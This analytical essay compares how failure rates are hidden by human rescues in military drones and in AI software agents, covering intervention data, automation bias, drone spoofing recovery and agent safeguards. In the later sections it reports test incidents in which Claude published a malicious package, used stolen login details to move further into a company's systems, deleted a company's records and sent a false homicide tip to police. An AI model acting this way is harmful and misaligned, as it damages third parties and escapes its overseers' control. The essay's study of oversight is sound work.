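A crash leads to an investigation, but a flight in which the pilot corrects a wrong course and lands normally does not. *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control* (El Safany and Bromfield, 2025) covers 60 British accidents, mostly involving small commercial or emergency-service drones. Operators recovered the aircraft in only three, or 5%. The share of failing drones that operators save could be much higher, because the ones they save seldom appear in accident reports. If operators had also saved 540 drones without anyone reporting it, the share would be 543 out of 600, or about 90%.

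Near-miss reports can fill part of this gap if operators file them. Suppose 1,000 missions include 20 failures and 180 rescues, but operators report only 18 of the rescues. An analyst would put the underlying failure rate at 3.8% instead of 20%.

Software can log interventions automatically. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on an AI model for research and engineering, analyses 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model's development. Agents ran into difficulties on 588 tasks. People resolved about 447 of these (76%), the agents resolved 135 alone (23%), and 6 stayed unresolved (1%). People therefore rescued 98.7% of the 453 tasks that the agents did not resolve alone. Over all 769 tasks, the recorded failure rate would be 0.8% if only unresolved tasks counted as failures. The underlying rate, which also counts the tasks that people rescued, would be at most 59%, because an agent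 might have solved some of these problems if people had waited.

Not every intervention is a rescue, either. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes AI agents that rewrite programs in another programming language. The agents asked for help 125 times, and an automated stand-in for the user settled 96 of the requests. Of the 29 that reached a person, 17 needed only a clearer explanation of the task or how to work on it, and six involved an agent that had gone off track. Counting all 125 requests as faults would make the agents look much less reliable than they were.

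The final result can hide most of the corrections made along the way. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in another 45.7%. Yet a language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Among the 50 lowest-rated sessions, a common problem was that the user had stopped the agent before it delivered anything useful. An intervention can therefore be counted as a failure even if it prevented something worse.

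Intervention counts also depend on the supervisor. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's data on its coding agent. New users interrupt about 5% of the agent's steps. Experienced users interrupt about 9%, even though they let the agent work without approvals in twice as many sessions. They have moved from checking each step to intervening when something looks wrong, so their higher interruption rate doesn't mean the agent got worse.

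People overseeing autonomous systems probably correct familiar failures more often than new ones. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical code, and 57% wanted a pause when instructions were ambiguous. The developers mostly asked for check-ins at points where they had already seen agents go wrong, so an attacker would look for other points.

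The most direct way to measure a rescue share is to withhold the rescue at random. *Wink* (2026) reports a live trial of a system that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and tries to correct it. The agents' calls to other software failed 5.07% of the time with the system and 5.29% without it, so the system prevented about 4% of those failures. Engineers also intervened 4.2% less often per session with the system. An air force could run a similar trial over a test range by disabling the operator's controls on randomly chosen flights while keeping a separate emergency cut-off. This would measure how many ordinary faults operators correct, but not how many they would correct under attack.

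### When people cause the failure

Operators also cause failures that the machine would have avoided. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* attributes 40% of mishaps with the Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, to human error in fiscal 2019–2021, up from 17% in the previous three years. That share would rise even if crews made no more mistakes than before, provided engineers fixed mechanical faults. But the rate of the less serious Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled as flying hours fell, so crews may have made more mistakes because they had less practice.

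In the accidents El Safany and Bromfield studied, operator error accounted for 6% of the initial causes and 14% of the contributing factors, while manufacturing faults accounted for 34% of the causes. Much of the gap between their figures and the Army's could come from the rules for assigning blame. If a propeller comes loose and the operator reacts badly, one investigator may record a manufacturing fault and another a human error.

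Adding human-caused failures to the formula gives

recorded rate = u × (1 − r) + (1 − u) × c,

where u is the underlying rate, r the rescue share and c the chance that a person spoils a task that would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions and 5 are wrong. A supervisor stops 3 of the wrong ones but also rejects 10 good ones. Wrong actions fall from 5% to 2%, but total failures, including the good actions that never happened, rise from 5% to 12%. The supervisor may still be worth having if a wrong action means shooting down a friendly aircraft and a rejected one means a short delay.

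A supervisor can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that advises air traffic controllers on landing order. A controller who can't understand its advice in time may follow it blindly, or learn to ignore it even when it is right. The paper's method helps designers find such problems early, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

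To rescue a mission, a person has to notice the problem, choose the right response and act in time. If the chances of success at these steps are 90%, 80% and 70%, people will rescue only about 50% of the missions that run into trouble. In 55% of the British accidents, operators made no attempt to recover the drone. Some had too little time, some had lost sight of it, and others received no warning. Operators with more flying hours attempted recovery more often, though this was not true of the few with over 1,000 hours.

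ARI, a US advocacy group, argues that rushed decisions turn human supervision of autonomous weapons into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. The exemption makes sense because a Scud travels about 10 km in five seconds. But extra time helps only if people have a way to check the machine, and the Patriot crews of 2003 often had none.

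### After the link or the navigation fails

When a drone loses its link, it can return along a preloaded route only if it still knows where it is. An opponent can prevent this by blocking satellite navigation or sending false signals. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones*, describe a defence that gives the drone a second controller. Suppose false signals make the drone "believe" that it is too high, so it starts to descend:

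1. The software compares the reported position with the movement that its own control commands should have produced.
2. If the two disagree, it switches from the normal controller to the recovery controller.
3. The recovery controller stops using the suspect sensor and estimates altitude from a physical model of the drone.
4. It then steers the drone to a safe height or area.

The example comes from Iran's claim that it used a cyber-attack to make a US RQ-170 surveillance drone land on Iranian territory. The recovery method performed better than earlier ones in the researchers' tests. But planners have to load the safe areas before the mission, and recovery fails if they leave one out or if an area has become dangerous. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having an AI model choose safe areas during the flight, though they acknowledge that it could pick an unsafe one.

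Simpler automatic recovery often fails too. In about a fifth of the British accidents, operators relied unsuccessfully on a return-to-home function or a kill switch. No recovery system that needs electricity works after a total power failure. The success rate can't be calculated from these accident records because they exclude drones that returned home safely.

Even partial recovery can reduce failures from jamming. In the earlier example, jamming on a quarter of missions raised the failure rate from 2% to 6.5%. If automatic recovery saved half of the missions that went wrong under jamming, the rate would fall to 4%.

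An armed drone could instead be programmed to continue its attack after losing contact. That may save the mission, but ARI points out that nobody can then recall the weapon if its target turns out to be wrong.

### Saving the machine, the mission or the victim

A recovery controller usually saves the drone by abandoning its task. Suppose 20 of 100 missions go wrong. Automatic recovery brings 15 of those drones home, 3 with the task already done, and the other 5 crash before finishing. The loss rate is 5%, but 17% of missions failed. The Lightning Bug's loss and failure rates differed in a similar way, since helicopters could recover drones that had missed their targets.

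Neither rate includes harm to others, so neither counts the two friendly aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003. The batteries were undamaged and could fire again. To prevent that kind of failure, someone has to intervene before the launch.

### Cheap machines get harder missions

Commanders accept more risk with machines they can afford to lose. If only money mattered, a mission would be worth flying as long as

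chance of loss < value of the mission / cost of the machine.

A mission worth $1 million would justify a 3.3% chance of losing a $30 million aircraft, or a 33% chance of losing a $3 million drone. A crew on board would lower the acceptable risk much further.

This changes the recorded loss rate even if the machines are equally good. Suppose a commander has 60 missions with a 1% risk of loss, 30 with a 5% risk and 10 with a 20% risk.

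| Highest risk accepted | Missions flown | Expected losses | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.6 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 2.1 | 2.3% |
| Any | 100 | 4.1 | 4.1% |

Risk-taking can also hide an improvement. If engineers halve the risk on every mission, a commander with a 10% limit will start flying the 10 most dangerous missions as well. The loss rate then falls only from 2.3% to 2.1%, so an analyst who looked only at that rate would conclude that the engineers had achieved very little.

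The US Air Force encourages commanders to think this way by leaving drones lost on knowingly risky missions out of its accident reports. Users of software agents may behave similarly. According to The Decoder, they approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions at first and in more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. If agents became more reliable over the same period, users could still see as many failures as before.

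### Stopping an agent does not undo its actions

A company can stop a software agent in seconds, restore its files from a backup and start another copy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, and that only a tiny fraction, such as messages to outsiders, are irreversible. But the SWE-chat sessions contain over 2 million tool calls, so if even 0.1% of those had been irreversible, that would be over 2,000 irreversible actions.

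Two break-ins by Anthropic's Claude during testing show that harm can spread quickly and that ending the test run cannot always reverse it. In one, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic found that 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the other, Claude deleted a real company's records.

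Safeguards change these rates as operators do for drones. The models ran without the protections that Anthropic adds to its released products, so their break-in rate is closer to an underlying rate than to what customers would see. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the three incidents it had studied most closely. One set of filters would have blocked all three, and another would have blocked two. With so few cases, the exact 95% confidence interval for the second set's block rate is 9% to 99%. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic now uses to block suspicious actions and alert a person. This can raise the rescue share without changing the model.

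### Failures nobody notices

Ground crews know within hours that a drone is missing, even if they never learn why, but an agent's failure can go unnoticed for months. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had detected the break-in. The fourth break-in dated from January 2026 but came to light only in August. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, and that the police heard about it nine days after that. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

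If people notice only a share d of the failures that remain after rescues, the formula becomes

recorded rate = underlying rate × (1 − rescue share) × d.

With a recorded rate of 2%, a rescue share of 90% and half of the remaining failures unnoticed, the underlying rate is 40%.

Users can also accept faulty work. In SWE-chat, developers kept 65% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in sessions where they and the agent both wrote code. Yet the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code. The projects may have differed, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the code is safe.

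### Which military measures carry over

Some military measures work for software agents after a change of unit, while others depend on the machine being expensive or hard to replace.

| Military measure | Use for software agents |
|---|---|
| Losses per sortie | Good as failures per task, if someone checks the finished work |
| Losses per flight hour | Poor, because agents work at very different speeds |
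| Share of the fleet lost | Poor, because a new copy costs almost nothing |
| Friendly shootdowns per engagement | Good as harmful actions per risky action, such as a payment |
| Share of planned targets photographed | Good as the share of tasks completed correctly |
| Share of bombs stopped at each stage | Good as the share of attacks that each safeguard stops |

Despite these differences, an imperfect comparison with the military cases can still set useful bounds. If operators prevent more failures than they cause, the same machine under the same conditions would fail at least as often without them as it did with them. A company whose supervised agents fail on 2% of tasks therefore has no basis for promising a lower rate once it removes the supervisors, even if it doesn't know its rescue share.

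Bounds taken from a different machine are weaker, so the V-1's 77% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for a software agent. The military records are more useful for judging how much a failure rate can change once an opponent adapts. The FP-1's maker says its failure rate tripled within two years, so a company should check whether its safeguards could cope if attacks on its agents became three times as successful. That is not the worst case, because copies of an agent share the same weaknesses.
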